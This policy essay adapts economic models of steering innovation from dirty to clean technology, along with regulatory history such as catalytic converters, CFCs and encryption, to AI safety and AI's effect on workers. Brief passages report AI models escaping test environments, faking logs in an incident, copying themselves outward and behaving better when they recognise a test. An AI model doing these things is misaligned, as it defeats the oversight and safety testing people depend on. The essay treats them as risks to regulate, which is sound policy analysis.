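The economy in the model runs on two inputs, one clean and one dirty, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. Workers produce each input with machines designed for it. Each period, every scientist chooses whether to try to improve clean machines or dirty ones. A scientist who succeeds makes one machine better by a fixed percentage and earns the profits from it for one period. After that, other scientists can build on the improvement. The number of scientists is fixed, so more clean research means less dirty research.

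Dirty production damages the environment, which partly recovers on its own. If environmental quality falls to zero, it stays there, and Acemoglu and colleagues call this a disaster.

Scientists work wherever they expect to earn more. The expected profit of clean research relative to dirty research is

(η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d).

Here c and d stand for clean and dirty, η is the chance that a scientist succeeds, p is the price of the input, L is the number of workers who produce it, and A is how advanced its technology is. Acemoglu and colleagues set α, the share of income that goes to machines, at one third.

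The price effect, which is the term with prices, favours the less advanced technology because its input is more expensive. The market-size effect, L_c / L_d, favours the input with more workers, since they need more machines. The productivity effect, A_c / A_d, favours the more advanced technology, because a discovery in that technology improves a machine that is already better.

The balance between these effects depends on how easily buyers can replace one input with the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If ε is 3, a 1% rise in the relative price of the clean input reduces its relative sales by about 3%. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes and research tends to go to whichever technology is ahead. If scientists are equally likely to succeed in both, relative profit is approximately

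(A_c / A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1)).

Suppose that clean technology is half as advanced as dirty technology. The clean input then costs 59% more, which makes the price effect 2. The productivity effect is 0.5, so the two cancel, leaving only the market-size effect. With ε at 3, the market-size effect is 0.5^(4/3) = 0.40, where the exponent is ⅔ × 2. Clean research therefore earns 0.40 times as much as dirty research, so a subsidy has to multiply its reward by about 2.5 before scientists will switch.

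| Clean technology half as advanced | ε = 3 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean units sold per 100 dirty units | 25 | 1 |
| Profit of clean research relative to dirty | 0.40 | 0.016 |
| Reward increase needed | 2.5 times | 64 times |

The better substitute needs the larger subsidy here because buyers who can switch easily have almost no reason to buy the worse product. The approximation also leaves out progress during the current period. With the paper's five-year periods and 2% annual growth, including that progress raises the 2.5 only to 2.6 but the 64 to roughly 100.

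The 64 is still a little misleading, because a clean product with such close substitutes and such inferior technology would hardly sell. For people to buy 25 clean units for every 100 dirty ones at an elasticity of 10, clean technology would already have to be about 81% as advanced as dirty technology. Acemoglu and colleagues start their numerical example from the real market shares of fossil and other fuels, and the resulting subsidy is smaller and ends sooner at an elasticity of 10 than at 3. Most measurements are closer to 3 than to 10. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, cite estimates of between 2 and 3 for clean and dirty energy generally, and above 3 for electricity.

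Without a subsidy, the gap widens because all the scientists work on dirty technology. Their discoveries make that technology still more profitable to improve, so the next scientists have even less reason to switch. Past research therefore locks in the direction of later research, even if the clean technology would eventually have been just as good.

### When a temporary subsidy is enough

The same process can favour clean technology once it is ahead. In the example with an elasticity of 3, suppose the subsidy moves every scientist into clean research, so that clean technology improves by 2% a year while dirty technology stands still. After 20 years clean technology is 74% as advanced as dirty technology, and the subsidy only has to multiply the reward for clean research by 1.5. The two technologies are level after about 35 years. Soon afterwards the government can end the subsidy, because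 clean research is now more profitable than dirty research.

Whether this prevents a disaster depends on the elasticity. With α at one third, Acemoglu and colleagues find three cases:

- If ε is at least 1.5, dirty production stops growing once research has switched, and a temporary subsidy can be enough.
- If ε is between 1 and 1.5, growth in the clean sector keeps raising demand for the dirty input, so the government has to intervene permanently.
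- If ε is below 1, the economy needs both inputs, and only an end to growth prevents a disaster.

Even in the first case, the environment has to be healthy enough at the start to survive the transition.

The optimism also applies only to research on technologies that replace the dirty one. In another version of the model, scientists can make existing machines more productive or less polluting. Subsidies for less polluting machines can still prevent a disaster, but they have to be permanent and slow long-run growth. A substitute technology may therefore eventually be profitable without subsidies, whereas a safety technology gives its owner little extra to sell.

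### Why a tax alone is expensive

The model has two market failures that matter for this choice. Producers ignore the damage that their pollution does to other people, and scientists ignore the value of their discoveries to later scientists. A carbon tax corrects the first directly. (Acemoglu and colleagues also correct monopoly prices with a separate subsidy for all machines.)

All scientists build on earlier work, but Dechezleprêtre and Hémous explain that the second failure harms clean research in particular because of timing. If the economy is going to switch, the dirty technology has most of its market now, while the clean technology has most of its market later. In an invented example that already allows for pollution, a dirty discovery is worth 10 to its inventor and another 5 through the later discoveries that build on it, while a clean one is worth 6 and another 20. Society gains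 more from the clean discovery, 26 against 15, but the inventor earns more from the dirty one. Longer patents would help, but even a permanent patent that paid inventors for their own improvements would not pay them for the value of what others built on those improvements.

A high enough tax can redirect research by itself. In this model, a tax at rate τ on the dirty input multiplies the relative profit of clean research by (1+τ)^ε. With an elasticity of 3, a 36% tax has the same effect on research as multiplying the reward for clean research by 2.5, since 1.36³ ≈ 2.5. But if the pollution justifies a tax of only 10%, the other 26 points push people away from a product whose replacement is still much worse. A government could instead get the same effect on research with a 10% tax and a subsidy that multiplies the reward by 1.9.

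In the paper's numerical example, relying on the tax alone costs the equivalent of 1.0% to 3.2% of consumption, depending on the elasticity and on how heavily the government discounts the future. In one version with an elasticity of 10, the tax has to start 40 times higher than it would with a subsidy.

### The cost of waiting

Delay lets dirty technology get further ahead. If the government in the first example waits ten years while dirty technology improves by 2% a year, the subsidy must raise the reward for clean research by a factor of 3.3 instead of 2.5. Clean technology then takes 45 years to catch up instead of 35, so, including the ten-year wait, it catches up 20 years later than it would have without the delay. The economy grows slowly during the catch-up period because scientists are improving the technology that people use less.

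The cost of delay depends heavily on the discount rate. In the paper's numerical example with an elasticity of 10, a ten-year delay costs the equivalent of 8.5% of consumption if the government discounts the future by 0.1% a year, but only 0.7% if it discounts by 1.5%. With an elasticity of 3 and the higher discount rate, the cost is just 0.04%, because the best policy would wait about 50 years before moving research to clean technology anyway. The claim that delay is expensive is therefore less robust than the claim that a tax alone is expensive.

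### Estimates from American energy companies

*Transition to Clean Technology* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016) presents a later model that uses data on research spending, patents, sales and employment at American energy companies from 1975 to 2004. In the model, clean and dirty technologies compete product by product. Most clean discoveries improve on earlier clean technology, but the improved version may still be too far behind the dirty technology to sell. Occasionally, a clean breakthrough overtakes the dirty technology at once.

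The best policy again uses both instruments. Relying only on a carbon tax costs the equivalent of a permanent 1.9% fall in consumption, and delaying the best policy by 50 years costs 1.7%. The number of scientists in the model is fixed, so the subsidy is meant to move them from one kind of technology to another rather than increase the total amount of research. If carbon did no harm, or if there were only one kind of technology, the government would have no reason to subsidise research.

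In an earlier version (Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, 2014), the subsidy is highest at the start and falls as clean research becomes profitable. The carbon tax starts low and peaks at almost 90% after about 130 years, but without a subsidy it rises above 300%. If the government waits 50 years, the best policy from then on is weaker, because dirty technology is so far ahead that a quick switch is no longer worthwhile.

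A subsidy can also be too small to work on its own. The 2014 version estimates that federal money amounted to a 43% subsidy for clean research relative to dirty research. With no carbon tax, that subsidy would not redirect research, and the eventual loss would be close to 100% of consumption. Adding a 23% carbon tax to the same subsidy reduces the loss to 1.2%.

The cost of delay depends heavily on how much damage carbon is assumed to do. If that damage is five times as large, a 50-year delay costs about 12.5% instead of 1.7%. The model also has no threshold beyond which damage suddenly becomes much worse, so its cost estimates are a poor guide to catastrophic risks.

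### What would count as clean or dirty AI

To apply the argument to AI, a government would first have to decide which systems are dirty. Autonomous general-purpose agents are a plausible choice, and non-agentic systems such as LawZero's Scientist AI could be the clean substitute. But nobody can yet check an AI system for catastrophic risk the way they can check a running solar panel for carbon emissions, so a government might spend years subsidising a "clean" technology that turns out to be dangerous.

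The tax is even harder to design, because AI risk has no standard unit to tax, like a tonne of carbon. Compute is measurable, but clean systems and safety research use it too. A tax that raised the costs of clean and dirty AI by the same proportion would leave their relative profit unchanged, so it might slow AI down without redirecting it. A tax on the hours that agents work without human approval would target dirty AI more closely, but companies could avoid it by paying people to approve everything. Liability also charges companies for harm, but it doesn't work for catastrophes whose damages are more than a company could ever pay.

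Even with a good tax, the plan could take effect too late. Pollution builds up gradually, and the government in the 2012 model always knows how close it is to disaster, so it has time for a transition in which clean inputs take 30 years to reach 90% of production, or more than 100 years when the elasticity is 3. A single AI accident could do irreversible harm near the start of such a transition. It could also happen before there was any product to tax, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

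Derek Lemoine, an economist at the University of Arizona, uses a related climate model to compare the two instruments when each is used alone. He finds that a subsidy for clean research is more valuable than an emission tax unless climate change is especially costly or policy cannot begin soon. People who expect AI to be catastrophic believe something like the first exception, so they have reason to put more weight on restraining dangerous systems directly.

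AI also improves much faster than energy technology. If dirty AI doubled in ability every year, a one-year delay would turn a twofold gap into a fourfold one, and the reward for clean research would have to rise by a factor of 6.3 instead of 2.5. Clean AI could in principle catch up just as fast, but only if the subsidy moved all the researchers, so that dirty AI stopped improving. If a government funded one laboratory while the largest companies carried on as before, the gap could still widen every year. Myers's evidence that scientists need a lot of money to change direction makes a complete switch even less likely.

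The safer system may also be a poor substitute for the more convenient one. Where customers want finished work and not just answers, the elasticity of substitution could be below the 1.5 that the model requires for a temporary subsidy to work. The government would then have to support the safer system permanently or ban the more convenient one.

Scientist AI and agents could even be complements. If companies mainly use Scientist AI to monitor agents, improving it makes agents more attractive. That would still be worthwhile if each agent became much safer, but unlike replacing agents, it would not end the demand for dangerous systems.

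The American shale gas boom suggests how a partial improvement can do harm in the long run. In *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024) estimate that the boom cut emissions from US electricity by about 4.5% in the short run, because gas emits less carbon than coal. But it also made fossil fuel research more profitable, and the share of US patents that covered renewable energy fell from 1.9% in 2009 to 0.8% in 2016. In their model, emissions from electricity are 30 to 35% higher by 2100 than without the boom. With larger subsidies for clean research and higher carbon taxes, the boom could instead have been a considerable benefit.

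A somewhat safer kind of agent could have a similar effect by drawing customers and researchers away from systems that do not act on their own. That depends partly on how much research the two kinds of AI share. The 2012 model assumes that progress in fossil fuels does not improve solar panels, but in AI, better chips and training methods can help both a dangerous agent and its safer replacement.

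This overlap weakens lock-in, since the safer system does not have to repeat all the work that went into its rival. It also makes the subsidy less effective, because some of the research it pays for will improve the dangerous system too. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous review climate models in which knowledge spreads between technologies, and in one of them this spread makes research subsidies matter less. For AI, a subsidy is probably easiest to justify for research that a safer system needs and a dangerous one cannot easily use. LawZero's work on sorting facts from claims in training data is an example, provided that it does not simply make ordinary models more accurate.

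### Subsidising one competitor in a race

The climate models also leave out rivalry between individual developers. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. For each company,

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^a ÷ performance^θ.

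A and B measure how productive the company is at each kind of work, while a and β measure how well each kind responds to more compute. The last term, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. A company's chance of winning the race is its share of all the companies' total performance. Its safety score is the odds that it avoids a disaster, so a score of 9 means a 90% chance. Only the winner earns the prize, but everyone suffers from a disaster.

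The model gives another reason to be careful with a compute tax, which can make disaster more likely. Suppose that a and β are both 0.5, so that safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute. If θ is 1.5, a company that doubles its spending on both lowers its safety score by 16%, so taxing every company's compute makes disaster less likely. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises the score by 19%, and the tax makes disaster more likely. For identical companies, the dividing line is θ = a/β, and nobody knows which side of it real AI development falls on.

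Subsidising the more careful company can also make a disaster more likely. In an invented example, a careful developer has a 4% chance of causing a disaster and its rival has a 10% chance, so the chance that neither does is 0.96 × 0.90 = 86.4%. A compute subsidy lets the careful developer reduce its risk to 3%, but the rival is now further behind and takes less care, which raises its risk to 13%. The chance of avoiding a disaster falls to 0.97 × 0.87 = 84.4%. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its competitors often reduces overall safety. The subsidised developer may also spend much of the cheap compute on performance, since it is still trying to win.

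Which developer to subsidise depends on what "careful" means. Jensen and colleagues mostly use it for a developer that believes safety is expensive to achieve. If one developer believes this much more strongly than the other, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the careful one. That rule fails if any developer can cause a disaster, which seems more realistic for AI because an unreleased model can escape from a test. If "careful" instead means fearing a disaster more, it is often better to subsidise the less careful developer. The subsidy lets that developer compete a little less hard, while its rival is too worried about a disaster to reduce safety much.

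A very large subsidy works in almost every version of the model. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that nobody can compete with it, and it can spend its cheap compute on safety. But this assumes that the developer gains nothing from going faster once its rivals are beaten. The subsidy would also give one company the kind of dominance that Buterin considers dangerous in itself.

Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them. In their model, developers choose only once and cannot enter or leave the race. Still, the results show a gap in the argument for subsidies. The subsidies in the climate models reward work on a particular kind of technology, but a company that receives cheap compute can use it for anything.

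A government could narrow that gap by making the subsidy conditional on safety work it can check, or by paying for research at organisations that are not trying to win the race. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper compute. A contract with one developer would not stop its rivals from skimping on safety, so the government would also need a minimum standard for all developers.

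## When laws pushed industries to invent replacements

A government can also pass a technology-forcing rule, which sets a minimum standard that no product on the market meets and leaves the industry to invent one that does. According to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), such a rule sets a deadline but does not specify the technology, and its target has already proved feasible, at least in an experiment or pilot. Governments have tried such rules several times, along with taxes and bans, so there is some evidence of when such measures change what people invent.

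### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require pollution controls on cars sold in the county. The county's lawyers advised that the requirement would be void until a satisfactory device was on the market, which gave carmakers a reason not to develop one. By the late 1950s the engineer Eugene Houdry had invented a rudimentary catalytic converter, which turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones. But according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, carmakers kept such technology off the market for years, in what the US government called a conspiracy. The dispute ended in an antitrust settlement.

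The 1970 Clean Air Act required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides by 1975, although nobody knew how carmakers would do it. Edmund Muskie, the main sponsor in the Senate, accepted that industries might have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". Carmakers could use any method, but they could not sell a model until tests showed that it met the limits.

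The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* quotes General Motors' 1972 testimony to Congress that having to fit catalytic converters to all its 1975 models could conceivably stop its entire production. More than 80% of new cars sold in the United States in 1975 had converters, and by 1980 carmakers had stopped selling cars without them.

Carmakers still missed the original deadline. The first converters did not remove nitrogen oxides, and the government postponed or changed the limits in 1973, 1974 and 1977. It had little choice, because enforcing the original date would have meant shutting down one of the country's largest industries. Converters that handled all three pollutants arrived in large numbers only in 1981, after Congress had relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit.

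The Act also depended on a change outside the car industry. Lead in petrol ruins a converter, so drivers needed unleaded fuel. Later converters needed a precise mixture of air and fuel, which led carmakers to install sensors and onboard computers. A case study published by Equitable Growth (2016) concludes that regulation forced carmakers to start innovating, after which innovation sustained itself.

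Milder rules had worked less well than the stricter limits, which produced a better device and cleaner air. Carmakers met the limits of 1968 to 1974 mostly by adjusting engines, which made some cars harder to drive and less efficient. The National Research Council notes that this encouraged owners to tamper with the controls.

This is a before-and-after comparison, with no similar industry that was exempt from the law. In a review of the Act's first fifty years, Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues write that researchers have not yet rigorously evaluated its specific technology requirements. The timing is still strong evidence that the law caused the change, since carmakers had left a basic version of the device unused for more than a decade and then fitted the device to most of their cars in the year of the deadline.

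### The Montreal Protocol and substitutes for CFCs

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are cheap and stable chemicals, in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans from 1978, but pump sprays were already a cheap alternative, so the ban required little research. Some manufacturers looked for CFC substitutes for other uses but gave up around 1981. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of further regulation.

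In 1987 the Montreal Protocol committed rich countries to cutting CFCs in half by 1998. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, and threatened to ban trade with them in products made with CFCs. Chemists already knew which molecules might replace CFCs, but not how toxic many of them were, how to produce them cheaply in bulk or how to adapt existing equipment.

*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested whether the treaty led to more research on 14 of these substitutes. Dugoua searched the text of 2.6 million US patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for the molecules' names, then compared the trend with that of other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. For example, if annual patents rose from 10 to 60 for the substitutes and from 10 to 20 for the comparison chemicals, Dugoua would attribute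 40 of the extra patents per year to the treaty, an increase of 400% over the starting 10.

The actual estimate was also about 400% for patents, and 500% for articles. A second method, which weights the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes' earlier trend more closely, gives 135% for patents and 180% for articles. Both methods find a large effect, but its size is uncertain. Some chemists may also have switched from working on the comparison chemicals to working on the substitutes, which would inflate the difference.

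Dugoua finds that patents rose gradually after the treaty was signed, and that the rise became statistically significant in 1989. Some writers believe that companies already had the substitutes and were waiting for a treaty to create a market for them, but in that case one would expect a burst of patents straight after the signing. Consumer pressure is also an unlikely explanation, because patents rose about as much for molecules not used in consumer products. Dugoua knows of no government programme that subsidised the research.

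Like incremental regulation, the Montreal Protocol began with modest targets, which companies expected to be able to meet with enough research. That research made further cuts look cheaper, so in 1990 and 1992 governments agreed to a complete phase-out. Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade, partly through recycling and more careful use.

However, the treaty's targets were based only on damage to ozone. Many of the substitutes, including the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) now common in air conditioners, are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to amend the treaty in 2016 to phase HFCs down.

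### Fuel prices, car standards and the carbon market

Higher prices can also redirect invention, without a deadline or a target for each company. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) studies "clean" patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars and "dirty" patents on petrol and diesel engines. It counts only inventions with patents in Europe, Japan and the United States, to leave out trivial ones.

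Carmakers sell in different countries, so a fuel tax in one country affects some of them more than others. To measure this, the researchers estimated each company's fuel price based on where it had patented in the past. For a company with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Japan, American prices count for two thirds and Japanese prices for one third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. A 15% rise in American prices then counts as a 10% rise for that company.

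Companies facing higher fuel prices shifted towards clean inventions. In an earlier version of the study, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2012) estimated that a 10% higher price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Companies also tended to keep inventing the same kinds of technology as before, as the theory of taxes and research subsidies predicts. Research subsidies had no clear effect on clean patents, perhaps because most of the money went to making ordinary engines more efficient.

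Aghion and colleagues found no clear effect from emission standards either, but a newer study, *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* (Rozendaal and Vollebergh, 2025), did. It argues that many earlier standards had little effect on invention because the average carmaker already met them. It measures a standard by how fast carmakers have to cut emissions. If the average car emits 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre and the limit will be 130 in five years, carmakers have to cut 4 grams a year. If the average is already 125, they don't have to cut anything.

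By this measure, stricter standards between 2000 and 2016 clearly increased patents on electric and hydrogen cars. Fuel taxes also increased them, though less consistently. Rozendaal and Vollebergh found no evidence that either policy reduced dirty patents, so companies may have added clean research without cutting dirty research. The equivalent for AI would be more work on safer systems while capability research continued as before.

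The European Union's carbon market, which started in 2005, had a smaller effect. Power stations and factories above a certain size must hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) used that size cut-off to compare regulated companies with similar unregulated ones. The market increased low-carbon patents among regulated companies by as much as 10% without reducing their other patents, and there was no sign that it affected companies outside it.

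*Adopt or Innovate* (Calel 2020) found that regulated British companies patented more and spent more on low-carbon research, but did not necessarily emit less per unit of output in the short term. Earlier markets for other pollutants cut emissions mainly by spreading equipment that already existed. A government that wants companies to install an existing safeguard should therefore not judge its policy by patents. If it wants a new kind of AI instead, it should not expect immediate safety gains.

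### California's electric car mandate

In 1990 California's Air Resources Board required the seven largest carmakers to make zero-emission cars 2% of their sales in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery-powered cars. General Motors had shown a working prototype that January, so the target was technically feasible, but the batteries of the time were heavy and expensive and gave a short range.

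Carmakers built a few thousand electric cars and fought the rule. In 1996 the board dropped the targets for 1998 and 2001, and after lawsuits it let carmakers meet most of the 2003 target with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. General Motors built about 1,100 of its electric car, the EV1, leased them to drivers, then took them back and crushed most of them. Fully electric cars did not reach 10% of new car sales in California until the early 2020s.

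The mandate still did some good, because the board weakened it without abolishing it. Carmakers that fell short could buy credits from those that sold more electric cars than required. In early 2013 Tesla earned about $68 million from these credits, without which its first profitable quarter would have been a loss. It is hard to say how much the mandate sped up the development of electric cars, since makers of phones and laptops were also paying for better batteries.

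The cost of the replacement probably explains much of the difference from Montreal. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 of CFCs, a substitute that costs five times as much adds less than 2% to the price. A battery is one of the most expensive parts of an electric car, so its cost had a large effect on the car's price. By the same reasoning, a law could more easily require an AI monitor that adds 2% to the cost of running an agent than a replacement that does the agent's job at three times the cost.

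### Encryption and the conditions for a ban

The US government used export controls to try to hold back encryption, an existing technology that scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it. For much of the 1990s, American companies generally could not export software with encryption keys longer than 40 bits, so Netscape offered its early web browser with strong encryption in the US and weak encryption abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995, a French student used borrowed computers to try them and found a key in eight days.

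Strong encryption spread anyway. Supporters of an encryption program called PGP printed its code in a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weakened encryption designed to comply with the old controls, so the controls had made some people less safe.

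Restrictions on encryption had none of the advantages that Sandberg finds in the more successful bans. Anyone can copy code without the large, visible plants that nuclear weapons need. Every bank and online shop needed encryption, whereas bans on human reproductive cloning have held largely because few people want it. There was also no single point at which to enforce restrictions on encryption. With online gambling, the US government did not have to pursue individual gamblers because a 2006 law stopped banks and card companies from processing payments.

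Frontier AI has some of these advantages. Demand for it is enormous and developers work under several governments, but a few companies make most of the advanced chips and could play the role that banks played for gambling. Training also still requires large data centres, so a limit on training is more likely to hold than a ban on using models that people can already download.

A technology-forcing rule can make a ban easier to enforce by reducing demand for the banned product, whereas a ban that offers no replacement leaves all the original demand in place. Few people wanted CFCs once their refrigerators worked without them, and drivers could still buy cars after 1975.

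### What frontier AI has in common with the successes

| | Clean Air Act | Montreal Protocol | California, 1990 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | Grams per mile | Tonnes of CFCs | Share of cars sold | No agreed measure of safety |
| Credible penalty | No sale without approval, but with delays | Trade restrictions | Fines for each missing car | Strong in EU law, weak in California's |
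| Few large firms | Yes | Yes | Seven carmakers | Yes, but in rival countries |
| Replacement within reach | Rudimentary converter | Known molecules | Batteries too expensive | For some safety features |

California's mandate met every condition on this list except an affordable replacement, which suggests that the other three are not enough. But this is only one failure, and people remember these cases partly because their outcomes were clear. Having few firms seems to matter less for taxes. Aghion and colleagues' data cover 3,423 patent holders, and no regulator had to negotiate with them individually.

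The most favourable condition for AI is that few firms build frontier models. A regulator could test every frontier model made in the United States, and the companies might accept a demanding rule if it bound all their competitors. Foreign developers are a problem, but the Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem through trade restrictions. A country with a large market can also regulate first. European governments required new pollution controls on cars only after the controls had succeeded in the United States, according to the National Research Council.

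Penalties are less promising. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn, but withdrawing one that millions of businesses use would be as hard as closing the car industry would have been in 1975. A regulator could make the threat more believable by withholding approval only from new models, so that customers could keep the ones they already use.

Whether companies can develop a replacement in time depends on what the rule requires. LawZero's Scientist AI is still a research project, so requiring every company to switch to something like it by 2028 would resemble California's mandate more than the Clean Air Act. Monitors, secure test environments and reliable off switches are closer to the catalytic converter in 1970, because basic versions exist and companies have had too little reason to improve them.

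### A technology-forcing rule for AI

Suppose a law passed in 2027 applied to every new agent trained with more than 10^26 operations. From 2028, an agent could attempt something its developer had forbidden in at most one in 10,000 tasks, and from 2030, in at most one in 100,000. Developers could meet the limit through better training, an independent monitor or a different design. A public laboratory would test each agent before its developer sold it or even used it internally, because the attack on Hugging Face came from a model that was not yet on sale. The laboratory would keep testing agents in use, as US regulators do with cars, and could order a recall.

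Someone other than the AI developers might invent the solution. Gessner's *Environmental Regulation in the Car Industry and Technological Change Among Suppliers* finds that stricter European car standards increased clean innovation among the carmakers' suppliers. An AI rule could similarly create customers for LawZero or for companies that build tools for monitoring AI.

The arithmetic of the test is manageable. If an agent completes n independent tasks without a violation, the laboratory can be 95% confident that

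true violation rate < about 3/n.

Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 tasks without a violation, which a laboratory could run automatically. But the result applies only to tasks like those in the test, and there is no agreed list of tasks that represents what agents will do in actual use. The count also treats all violations alike. Over a million tasks, an agent that ignores a formatting rule five times would score worse than one that tries once to copy itself to an outside computer.

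Companies would also have a strong reason to focus on passing the test instead of making their products safe. Rozendaal and Vollebergh cite evidence that carmakers in the EU made cars perform better in the laboratory than on the road. Volkswagen went further and programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI model might do something similar without anyone programming it to. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, found that models sometimes recognised they were being tested and behaved better as a result.

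Inspectors could catch this kind of cheating in cars by measuring the exhaust on an ordinary road. They have no equivalent way to check a suspicious AI test result, because the most serious failures are rare and an agent may hide them. This is the weak point of technology-forcing rules for AI, because such a rule directs a whole industry's research at one measure. A bad measure could lead to years of work on models that are only good at passing tests.

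A government could start by requiring features it can measure, such as the ability to halt every running copy of a model within a minute, activity logs that an agent cannot alter, or test environments that withstand a month of attempts by an outside team to get an agent out. These requirements would have helped against the escape and the faked logs in the Hugging Face incident, though they would not make a model's goals safe.

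The government could tighten these limits every few years, as countries did under the Montreal Protocol, while paying independent laboratories to develop better tests of how agents behave. A limit on harmful behaviour itself would make sense once several laboratories could independently test the same model, get similar results, and use those results to predict how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

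## The dispute over steering AI to help workers

Economists' most direct debate about redirecting AI concerns its effect on jobs and wages. Some want governments to steer companies towards tools that make workers more valuable and away from tools that replace them. Others think nobody can tell these tools apart in advance, so they would let the technology develop and then help the people who lose from it.

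### The case that companies automate too much

Daron Acemoglu, who co-developed the models of gradual adoption and clean technology, and Simon Johnson are the leading advocates of steering. In testimony to the US Senate, Acemoglu (2023) attributed more than half, and perhaps three quarters, of the rise in US wage inequality since 1980 to automation. Earlier machines replaced workers too, but companies also created new kinds of work. More than 60% of American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

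Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give the newest full version of the argument in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026). They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do, a definition that few technologies clearly meet.

| Type of technology | Example | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Improves workers at existing tasks | Electric cable stripper | Unclear, because prices may fall |
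| Improves existing machines | Faster cable stripper | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Automates tasks | Cable-installing robot | Makes their expertise less valuable |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood oxygen meter | Helps newcomers, may hurt experts |
| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic cabling | Makes new expertise valuable |

AI can change the same job in different ways. One hypothetical tool guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through aircraft repairs, so airlines no longer need to pay for trained mechanics. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults, and a third prepares them for work on spacecraft, where there are hardly any existing experts to undercut.

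Acemoglu and colleagues think companies build too many automation tools, partly because automation weakens workers' bargaining power. Suppose a worker earns $70,000 at a very profitable firm but could produce and earn only $50,000 elsewhere. If a machine can do the same job for $60,000, the firm will buy it to save $10,000, even though the worker loses $20,000 and the two together are $10,000 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

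They also blame habit and ideology. The leading AI companies already know how to sell automation, and much of the field treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that exceeds all human abilities, as its highest goal.

### Taxes, purchasing and worker voice

Their proposals start with taxes. According to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), the effective US tax rate is 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment. If both rates were simple mark-ups, a worker costing $100 before tax would cost a firm $125.50, while software that does the same job for $115 before tax would cost $120.75. The firm would choose the software even though it costs more before tax. Taxing both at the same rate would remove this bias.

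Governments could also use their purchasing power. Public insurance pays for 43% of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spend on health care each year, and 92% of school spending is public. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest, for example, that public insurers set their payments to support care by nurses who use AI tools. Such purchasing power has spread technology before. After a 2009 law offered hospitals money for electronic health records and penalised those without them, the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade.

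They also want grants and prize competitions for AI that works well with people. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which they consider enough to make a difference. That seems optimistic given how much the largest AI companies spend on compute. The money would probably have the most effect if it went to narrow tools that those companies neglect.

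Finally, they want workers to have a say in how employers use AI, including through unions. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, but few workers could do the same. Only 6% of US private-sector workers belong to unions, and the share is even lower in the sectors most exposed to AI, as Ramamurti points out in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*.

### An innovation that raises output and lowers wages

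Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask when steering is better than simply paying the losers. An earlier version, by Korinek and Stiglitz (2025), includes a model of robots that do exactly the same work as people. In its simplest form,

output = √(capital × (workers + robots)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy has one unit of capital and one of labour. Without robots, output is 1, and competition divides it equally between workers and the owners of capital. Firms can then rent robots for 0.4 each. They add robots until another one would bring in only 0.4, which happens at 0.5625 robots. Output rises to 1.25, of which 0.225 pays for the robots. No firm will now pay a worker more than 0.4, because a robot does the same work for that price.

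| | No robots | Robots at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' income | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Capital owners' income | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| Total after paying for robots | 1.000 | 1.025 |

The economy is 2.5% richer, but workers are 20% poorer. A tax of 0.1 per robot would make robots too expensive to use, restoring the old wage but giving up the extra output. Alternatively, the government could allow robots and tax the owners, who have gained 0.125, to compensate the workers, who have lost 0.1.

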